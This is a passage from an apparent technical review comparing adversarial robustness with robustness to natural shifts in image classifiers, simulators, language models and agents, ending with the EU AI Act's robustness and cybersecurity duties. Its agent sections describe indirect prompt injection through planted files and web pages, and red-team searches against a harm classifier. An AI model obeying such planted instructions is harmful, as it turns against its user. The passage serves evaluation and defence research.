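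This weakens one objection to adversarial training, that it lowers clean accuracy. That loss accounts for most of the negative relative robustness in earlier networks. But it doesn't show that training on attacks helps with natural shifts, because the records are for attacks on standard ImageNet images, and a model this accurate would do well on ImageNetV2 based on its ImageNet accuracy alone.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to models that combine vision and language. Earlier defences briefly fine-tuned a finished CLIP model on attacked images. *Double Visual Defense* instead used attacked images throughout pretraining on web-scale data, and again when training a chat model to answer questions about pictures. Both stages substantially improved robustness to attacks. The project page compares both clean performance and robustness with those of earlier CLIP models. This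 comparison shows how much the defence reduces accuracy, but it does not measure effective robustness.

Adversarial training remains difficult at large scale. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to improve it on ImageNet with synthetic images brought limited gains. In the paper's own experiments, the loss oscillated and the networks overfitted to the attacks until Wu, Huang and colleagues changed the training procedure.

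*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its six categories of "attack" are random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, inserted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of the six is norm-bounded or uses gradients. The results therefore measure robustness to corruptions, occlusion and renditions, and they can't show whether resistance to small adversarial perturbations correlates with robustness to any of these.

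The study measures the attack success rate, which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after the change. On average, the rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually have more training data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the two effects together, the drops were 0.5 and 12.5 points. The quality of the data also seemed to matter. The attack success rate was lowest, at 10.3%, for DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't match it.

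The success rate only partly controls for standard accuracy. It excludes images the model misclassified from the start, but it can still fall when a model moves along the trend. Suppose again that the trend predicts 66% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 79% for a model with 90%. Neither model has any effective robustness. When Zimmerli and colleagues lack the unaltered originals, they approximate the success rate by dividing the lost points by standard accuracy. This gives about 17.5% for the first model (14 of 80) and about 12% for the second (11 of 90). Higher standard accuracy alone could therefore explain some of the larger models' advantage.

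In a small experiment in the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues directly tested whether robustness to one kind of image change carries over to others. They trained three ResNet-50 networks further on images covered with geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours.

To find out whether attacks during pretraining help a large model with natural shifts, a developer would have to train the same design on the same images twice, once with attacks and once without. Comparing the two models' accuracy on collections such as ObjectNet would measure relative robustness. Measuring effective robustness would also require a trend fitted to ordinary models with the same pretraining data, because using the trend for networks trained only on ImageNet would attribute any gain from the extra data to the attacks.

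## Whether worst-case search can be aimed at natural conditions

An attack searches a set of allowed changes for one that makes the model fail. Most objections to using adversarial results as evidence of reliability under ordinary conditions are about the set. An lp ball contains few natural changes, and a ball large enough to include frost also includes images with different correct labels. One response is to search over snow, darkness or camera angles instead of arbitrary pixel changes.

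### Learning a set of natural changes

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace x + δ with a function G(x, δ), which they call a model of natural variation. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene under different conditions. Training then looks for

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over δ in Δ of L(G(x, δ), y; θ) ]

where Δ is the range of allowed settings. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and δ has a norm limit, this is ordinary adversarial training.

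Some versions of G are easy to write down. Rotation, for example, needs only an angle. But no formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues learn G from data:

1. Collect one set of images in clear conditions and another in snow. They need no labels, and the two sets needn't show the same scenes.
2. Train a generative network to turn clear images into ones that look as if they came from the snowy set. Robey and colleagues mostly used MUNIT, an existing image-translation network, which encodes the content of an image (such as which sign it shows) separately from the conditions.
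3. Hold the content fixed and vary the numbers that encode the conditions. These numbers are δ. One setting might give a dusting of snow and another a blizzard.
4. Train the classifier on labelled clear images together with copies that G has altered.

The last step has three versions. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) picks settings at random. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random settings and trains on those with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) runs projected gradient descent on δ, as an ordinary attack does on pixels.

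### Gains and baselines

Robey and colleagues tested whether a generator that has seen only mild weather helps in severe weather. They used CURE-TSR, the traffic-sign collection with five severities of each condition. The generator learned from unlabelled images at severities 0 and 2, and the classifier learned by MRT from labelled clear images. The two baselines, ordinary training and PGD training on pixels, also had labelled images at severity 2. Accuracy at severity 5 was:

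| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixels | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

At severity 3 the gains were mostly smaller. In snow, for instance, MRT scored 88.0% and ordinary training 86.5%.

A generator can also help on images unlike those it learned from. One that learned to darken German signs raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images from 47.6% to 73.0%. On ImageNet-C, Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten classes and classifiers on fifty others. MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% on altered brightness and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog.

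These ImageNet-C comparisons have two weaknesses. The generator had learned from the same corruption used in the test, while the baselines had not been trained on it. AugMix, the strongest rival method, also scored only 0.6% to 1.1% on snow, contrast and brightness, below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty classes. Something probably went wrong in those runs, since AugMix did well on corrupted images in tests by Kireev and colleagues. On fog, where AugMix's score of 29.1% looks normal, it beat MDA.

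### Search against random sampling

Gradient search over pixels is far more effective than random noise at finding errors. But when Robey and colleagues searched over δ, the parameter that controls natural variation in their model, random sampling usually produced more robust classifiers than gradient search did. They compared all three of their training methods on seven shifts, and MAT, the method that uses gradient search, was the best on three and the worst on four.

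The number of dimensions may explain this. In the half-space model with n dimensions, a random change has to be about √n times as large as the worst-case change to cause an error. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, that factor is about 390. Robey and colleagues describe natural variation in such a photograph with eight numbers, so the factor falls below 3. A few random draws will then often come close to the worst setting, and a gradient search can improve on them only slightly.

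Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the methods on CURE-TSR's snow and rain, using a small network and averaging five training runs. The table gives results at the heaviest severity, using generators that also produced heavy weather.

| Training method | Accuracy in snow | Accuracy in rain | Calibration error in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Below 70% | 57.9% | Above 30% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | Below 70% | 54.0% | Above 30% |
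| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| MDA (random) | 76.1% | 59.2% | 20% to 22% |
| MRT (worst of ten) | 76.2% | 59.5% | 20% to 22% |
| MAT (gradient search) | 75.8% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

In snow, the three methods that use a generator are within half a point of each other, so the gain comes from the generator rather than the search. In rain, the search seems to help, but training severity matters more. Training on milder generated rain (severity 2 instead of 5) raised accuracy in the heaviest rain from 59.2% to 66.1% for MDA and from 62.8% to 70.2% for MAT.

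Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the accuracy and calibration of the best version of MDA and the best version of MAT for each kind of weather. Only one of the four differences was statistically significant, the 4.1 points of accuracy in rain (p = 0.016). This is modest evidence for the search, because making four comparisons raises the probability that one reaches this level by chance, and the versions were chosen by their results on the same test.

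The search also takes a lot of computation. MDA needs one altered copy of each image, while MRT tries ten and MAT takes ten gradient steps through the generator. MAT took the longest to train, followed by MRT, MDA, adversarial training on pixels and ordinary training. All the classifiers run at the same speed once trained.

AugMix was also at a disadvantage here because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out its penalty for inconsistent predictions, which was part of the version that did well for Kireev and colleagues. In mild snow, using a generator made little difference. At severity 2, adversarial training on pixels reached 96.6%, compared with 97.2% for a hybrid of MRT and MAT.

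### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Another way to search natural conditions is to look through real photographs for ones that a model gets wrong. ImageNet-A is the best-known collection of such photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and removing every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops. They also removed photographs for which either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence, then picked clear images by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs they started with.

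The 7,500 photographs in the final set also fool other networks. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2% on them, although ordinary networks usually exceed 90% on standard images of the same classes. Some errors show that networks relied on spurious features, such as associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

Adversarial training on pixels barely helped. It raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 network from 1.31% to 2.69%, while training on random noise raised it to 2.13%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on standard images of the 200 classes from 89.2% to 81.9%.

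These low scores partly reflect how the photographs were chosen. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against standard accuracy and found a "knee" at ResNet-50. Networks with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above it, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On datasets whose images were not chosen this way, such as ImageNetV2, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later networks were slow to recover it.

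A model's score on a set of another model's failures therefore depends partly on how similar the two models are. Taori and colleagues point to the same pattern in language tasks. Swag, a test of common-sense inference, contained questions filtered to be hard for existing models. When Swag was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

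However, the model used for filtering doesn't always score lowest on the images that remain. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) filtered ImageNet's test images using features from the network EfficientNet-B7. That network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, but it was still the best of the models tested.

ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how often errors occur, even for ResNet-50. The dataset excludes photographs that the network classified correctly and limits how often any one confusion can appear, so the share of hard dragonfly photographs in it does not reflect their share in the world.

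### Searching a simulator

Simulators let testers search over physical conditions directly. In a rendered street scene, δ can be the camera's angle, the height of the sun or the path of a pedestrian, and the tester knows the correct answer because they placed every object. Robey and colleagues mention earlier work that used differentiable renderers, which supply the gradient of the image with respect to such settings. When no gradient is available, the tester can treat everything as a black box by choosing the settings, running the simulation and checking whether the system fails.

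*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks. In all three, the tester starts from a safety property, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", and treats everything uncertain in the environment as a disturbance x.

- Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system violate the property.
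- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability density p(x).
- Failure probability estimation computes the chance that a disturbance drawn from p causes a failure.

Falsification is closest to an ordinary attack. It uses a cost function, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, to guide the search towards a collision. But a collision is nearly always possible, since an oncoming car could swerve across the road at the last moment. A search that ignores probability may therefore return only accidents that no driver could have avoided.

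Adaptive stress testing deals with this by giving the search a higher reward for finding more likely failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions. It was rewarded for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and the reward was larger if the pilots' behaviour was more probable under a model based on radar records of American airspace.

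The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the aircraft instructed to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases where the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem, which comes from coordinating the aircraft in pairs.

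*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep reinforcement learning to find failures with higher probability. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that even though the method rewards probability, it still tends to find unavoidable accidents and repeat the same types of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced more varied failures.

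### How often a failure occurs

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters by steering the pilots towards them, so this share does not estimate how often near-collisions happen. In almost six million simulated encounters without such steering, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.000174, or about one in 5,700. The share found by the search was about a thousand times as high.

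Probabilistic robustness, which Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents as a balance between average and worst-case performance, tolerates errors under a small share of the changes to an image. Applied to a model of natural variation, it requires

P[ f(G(x, δ)) = y ] ≥ 1 − t, for δ drawn from a stated distribution

where f is the classifier and t is the tolerance. A tolerance of zero is essentially the worst-case requirement. This definition applies to a single image, but it also limits the overall error rate. If 95% of images meet it with a tolerance of 1%, the model errs on at most 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%, of all draws.

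Suppose a single number δ describes the light on a road sign, with positive values for glare and negative values for darkness. δ follows a standard normal distribution, and the classifier fails when it exceeds 4.753, which happens once in a million draws. A search over all values from −6 to 6 finds this failure, so the classifier fails the worst-case test, but it passes a probabilistic test that tolerates a failure rate of one in a million or more.

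Random testing would probably miss this failure. Ten thousand draws have a 1% chance of including it, and estimating its frequency with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because it draws failures more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

1. Draw N values of δ from a different distribution q, here a normal distribution centred on 4.753. About half of them now cause a failure.
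2. Weight each failure by p(δ)/q(δ), its density under the real distribution divided by its density under q. A failure at δ = 5 gets a weight of about 0.0000038.
3. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by N.

For this example, about 540 draws give a standard error of 10%.

The tester has to know roughly where the failures are, and a worst-case search can help estimate their frequency by showing where to centre q. But if the classifier also fails in extreme darkness, when δ is below −4.753, the true failure rate is two in a million. Samples centred on glare would practically never include such darkness, so the estimate would stay at one in a million, and the tester would have no sign that it was wrong.

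In practice, falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Adaptive importance sampling adjusts the proposal distribution q as results come in. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that testers should mainly aim to estimate the failure probability, because doing so also finds individual failures and lets them pick out the most likely one.

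### How good the model of natural variation is

Both the search and the estimate depend on the model of natural variation. Suppose light on real roads varies 10% more than in the example, so δ has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Glare then causes about eight failures per million draws instead of one. Drawing more samples from the original distribution wouldn't reveal this, because the error is in p. A safety claim requires p to match the system's operational profile, including its rare extremes, for which there is the least data.

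Such errors can make a simulator overstate the likelihood of some failures and miss others. The ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so Lee and colleagues consider sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer than their model implies. It also assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obey instructions after a fixed delay, which could hide other failures.

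A learned generator may get the set of possible images wrong as well as their probabilities. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at eight points during its training and used each to train classifiers. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave almost no benefit, but the classifiers' robustness rose as the generator improved. They state that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect real conditions.

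A gradient search can make this worse if it finds settings where the generator distorts the sign instead of changing the weather. On one brightness test, going from one gradient step to ten lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. Robey and colleagues suggest that the longer search found more challenging conditions. It may also have found unrealistic images, and we can't distinguish the two from the accuracy figures.

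Most of the weather results don't show whether generators capture real weather, because the generators were trained on computer-generated snow and rain from CURE-TSR and ImageNet-C. The brightness and contrast tests on house numbers and German traffic signs are better evidence, because Robey and colleagues made them by sorting existing photographs. For classifiers trained on dark German signs and tested on bright ones, accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training, 34.7% with adversarial training on pixels and 64.8% with MAT. For those trained on low-contrast images and tested on high-contrast ones, accuracy was 44.5% with ordinary training and 69.4% with MDA. In both cases, the generator had learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the test conditions.

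Robey's thesis also applies learned generators to Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which standard accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital. The generators learn how slides differ among the training hospitals, and the test slides come from a different hospital. The thesis reports state-of-the-art results in medical imaging, so the approach can work on real shifts if the training data come from several places, but the generators can't introduce a kind of variation that is absent from all of them.

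## Attacks and ordinary failures in language models and agents

A language model reads and writes text, and an agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by clicking buttons or running commands. Neither has a natural equivalent of the budget ε, because a small edit such as deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting every word may preserve it. An early study, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), nevertheless used the norm-bounded definition from image research.

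### What replaces the norm ball

Some tests edit an existing prompt by misspelling words, swapping synonyms or rephrasing the instruction, ideally without changing the right answer. Ordinary users make similar changes by accident, and *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that typing errors have also been used as attacks. The worst-case bound therefore applies to accidental edits as well as attacks, but testers can't check every edit, since even a 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or more than three quadrillion.

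Other tests drop the original prompt and search for any text that makes the model misbehave. An attacker can also target an agent without writing its prompt, by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads while working for its user. This is called indirect prompt injection. Resisting an injection requires the agent to ignore an instruction, while coping with a slow server requires it to notice the problem and try again, and neither ability obviously implies the other.

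### When failures become harder to find

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which resistance to attack and the rate of ordinary failures did not change together. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Hired writers looked for injuries that the classifier would let through. They could write anything they liked, and later had a software tool to help them. The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and repeated the process.

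| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked in ordinary stories | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After adversarial training, failures took about twice as long to find, but performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. The test on ordinary stories was too small to detect even a halving or doubling of the miss rate. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. People had already labelled 100,033 story excerpts for this test, and they would have had to label about a million to see 20 misses instead of two.

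The time to find a failure also depends on who searches for it. Against the final classifier, the hired writers mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. Researchers on the team used different tactics and still found explicit injuries that it missed.

Later work has tried to measure very low failure rates. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting the path to it into more likely stages and multiplying their probabilities. For example, six stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of this to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling, with samples drawn from a model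 steered towards harmful answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

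Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
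2. Rank them. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds.
3. For the ten highest-ranked queries, fit the curve −ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k), where C and k are constants. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this shape.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when n grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches about 2.05 at n = 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries would cause the failure about 13% of the time, although few queries in the test caused it even 1% of the time.

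The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one, as with repeated tries in the test set attack. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 misuse queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample instead of its tail, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

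A language model, rather than real users, wrote the queries in these experiments, and most were requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers generated instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then checked whether any led the model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. A developer could apply the same method to a sample of real traffic, but it assumes that future queries resemble the sample, so it extrapolates to more queries but not to new kinds of query. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift.

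### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work, so it depends on which attacks the tester tries. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted injections in the files and other material that agents encountered during 40 computing tasks. The success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models. They tested defences on cases where attacks succeeded unusually often, and the average success rate on those cases without a defence was 58.2%.

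The chance that a user's task goes wrong depends on how often agents encounter injections, as well as on these figures. If one task in 10,000 contained an injection and 20% of injections succeeded, one task in 50,000 would be hijacked. The test doesn't measure how often injections occur, and attackers can change both that frequency and the success rate. *AgentCanary* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that adapted to the agent's responses. The adaptive attacks lowered the overall security scores of ten of the twelve models, and the size of the change did not follow the models' original ranking.

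Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues start from a distribution of queries, so they estimate how often failures occur under that distribution. An optimised search, like a search in a simulator, doesn't estimate how often failures occur, and it may miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input.

Scoring mistakes can distort attack success rates too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same records of agents' actions and found a success rate of 21.7% when it counted every use of the attacker's target tool, but 1.2% when it counted only uses that did what the attacker asked. Another mistake was to attribute failures to a defence when they came from ordinary environment errors or from tasks that the model was too weak to do. Such mistakes could create a spurious correlation between attack results and natural failures, or hide a real one.

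### Agents in imperfect environments

Tests of agents under ordinary disturbances are newer. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) applied nine common corruptions to 369 desktop tasks. It defines corruption robustness as average success when something disturbs the screen, the agent's actions or the state of the computer. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is defined by how an agent handles high-risk tasks, such as illegal acts or leaks of private data. Both measures are averages, so even the adversarial one doesn't include a worst-case search.

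The researchers tested nine models. The best, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a small model specialised in operating computers. The table compares it with an improved version they built.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Login request | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 21.2% |
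| Minimised window | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| No network | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Average of the nine corruptions | 18.1% | 22.3% |

The published averages, 18.7% and 22.9%, include the uncorrupted condition. Sun and colleagues built the improved version by training the model further in corrupted environments and adding a second copy that checks for unexpected changes. It scored 3.6 points higher without corruption and 4.2 points higher with it, so the gain may come largely from better general performance as an agent. Pop-ups and login requests are exceptions, with gains of about ten points each.

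The general-purpose models in the test, such as GPT-4o, completed at most 11% of the tasks even without disturbances. Agents have improved a lot since those models came out, but newer ones are also fragile. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents under 42 kinds of interface noise, such as delays, pop-ups and inconsistent labels. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three tries fell by 13.8% to 78.6% of its original value. Since six of the seven agents shared a language model, much of this spread probably comes from the software around the model or from the tasks. The noise also made unsafe actions more likely, even though there was no attacker.

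Counting a task as passed after one success in three tries can hide a loss of reliability. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) made agents' tools fail at random. The share of tasks with at least one success in three tries stayed fairly stable, while the share with three successes fell by up to 24 percentage points. Similarly, if the chance of success on each try drops from 90% to 80%, the chance of at least one success in three drops from 99.9% to 99.2%, but the chance of three successes drops from 73% to 51%.

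Ordinary robustness also involves more than one ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models under tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased instructions, but excluded attacks. Most models handled the failures and new formats well. The models differed much more in how well they handled rephrasing, though it might seem the easiest of the three.

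### Whether one predicts the other

No one seems to have published a correlation between attack success and natural failures for current agents. Most benchmarks measure only one of the two. In their survey of related benchmarks, Wu and colleagues group those focused on security separately from those focused on everyday noise.

A few studies test both attacks and ordinary failures. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested models that locate buttons and other items on a screen. These models were highly sensitive to both adversarial changes and low resolution, but this doesn't show that the models most resistant to one are also the most resistant to the other. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, exposed web agents to network errors, server errors and slow-loading pages, and also to a malicious pop-up. They compared three language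 models, which is too few for a meaningful correlation between resistance to the attack and resistance to the ordinary failures.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, did calculate one, for three older models. Their adversarial tests used edited prompts, and their tests of distribution shift used product reviews and medical cases. The relationship was neutral for Llama-2-7b, negative for Llama-2-13b and positive for Mixtral. One defence, in which the model cleans up its input before answering, shows how the sign can change:

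| Model | Accuracy on edited prompts, before and after | Accuracy on product reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 77.4%, then 58.3% | 75.7%, then 80.5% |
| Mixtral | 80.2%, then 85.5% | 80.7%, then 84.7% |

These correlations are very weak evidence. Each is based on three or four versions of a model per test, and the medical test had only 100 cases. One of the medical results for Llama-2-7b also looks like a misprint, because accuracy is listed as 60% and recall as 16%, while the two figures are identical in the table's other eleven entries. If the 60% was used in the calculation, it could have distorted the neutral result.

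For newer models, the closest evidence compares attack success with general ability. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found a correlation of −0.31 using a different test, but it was not statistically significant. In both cases, ability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success. Ability is also an imperfect guide to ordinary reliability, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly.

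Nguyen and colleagues found that models which took more steps on undisturbed tasks were easier to attack by injection, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, the correlation between session length and attack success was about zero, so the number of steps probably does not explain why those models are vulnerable.

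## How law and standards divide attacks from natural disturbances

Regulators, like the makers of most agent benchmarks, treat attacks and ordinary failures separately. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does this in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to diagnose patients or decide who gets credit. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats.

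Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness in machine-learning research and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. Paragraph 4 applies when a hospital's new X-ray machine produces images that look different, and paragraph 5 applies when someone alters the images to change a diagnosis.

EU documents have not always made this distinction. The 2019 expert guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27, in the introductory text of the final Act, still describes resistance to attack as technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of the guidelines.

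### Problems with dividing by intent

Nolte and colleagues object that the division conflicts with the older EU Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could damage network and information systems, intentional or not. The AI Act restricts cybersecurity to intentional actions, yet its Article 42 accepts a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A test of accidental failures could therefore support a cybersecurity certificate even though Article 15 treats such failures as a matter of robustness. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also uses "cybersecurity" in two ways. Its *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* analyses standards for cybersecurity in a "narrow sense" separately from those for trustworthiness.

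The two duties also differ in strength. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, so Nolte and colleagues read the robustness duty as slightly stricter. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. Neither duty requires perfection, since the Act allows some remaining risk. Because the duties are separate, a good result against attacks doesn't by itself show that a system meets the robustness duty in paragraph 4.

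The Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which can include the language models behind chatbots, to carry out adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no corresponding requirement for these models to cope with noisy data or distribution shift. A provider could therefore do all the required adversarial testing without measuring how often the model fails in ordinary use. If the model is part of a high-risk system, Article 15 also applies to that system. The cybersecurity duty isn't limited to deliberate attacks, because recital 115 lists accidental leaks of a model among the threats.

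Article 15 also applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests a single model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. This is difficult when components affect each other's failures. In the tests of sticker attacks on commercial cars, for example, the cars' memory for signs probably protected them from stickers that fooled a network on single images.

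Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on altered data. Nolte and colleagues warn that the size of this gap depends on the accuracy metric, which the provider chooses. Even with a fixed metric, a smaller gap doesn't always mean fewer errors on the altered data.

### When the duties apply

The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for instance in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

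Most of the Act does not apply directly to a group of products that includes cars and aircraft. The laws for those sectors will eventually include requirements that correspond to Article 15. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group.

The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The rule doesn't apply to robustness, so the provider still needs separate evidence for paragraph 4.

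### The state of the harmonised standards

Article 15 sets no test methods or pass marks. Those are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity.

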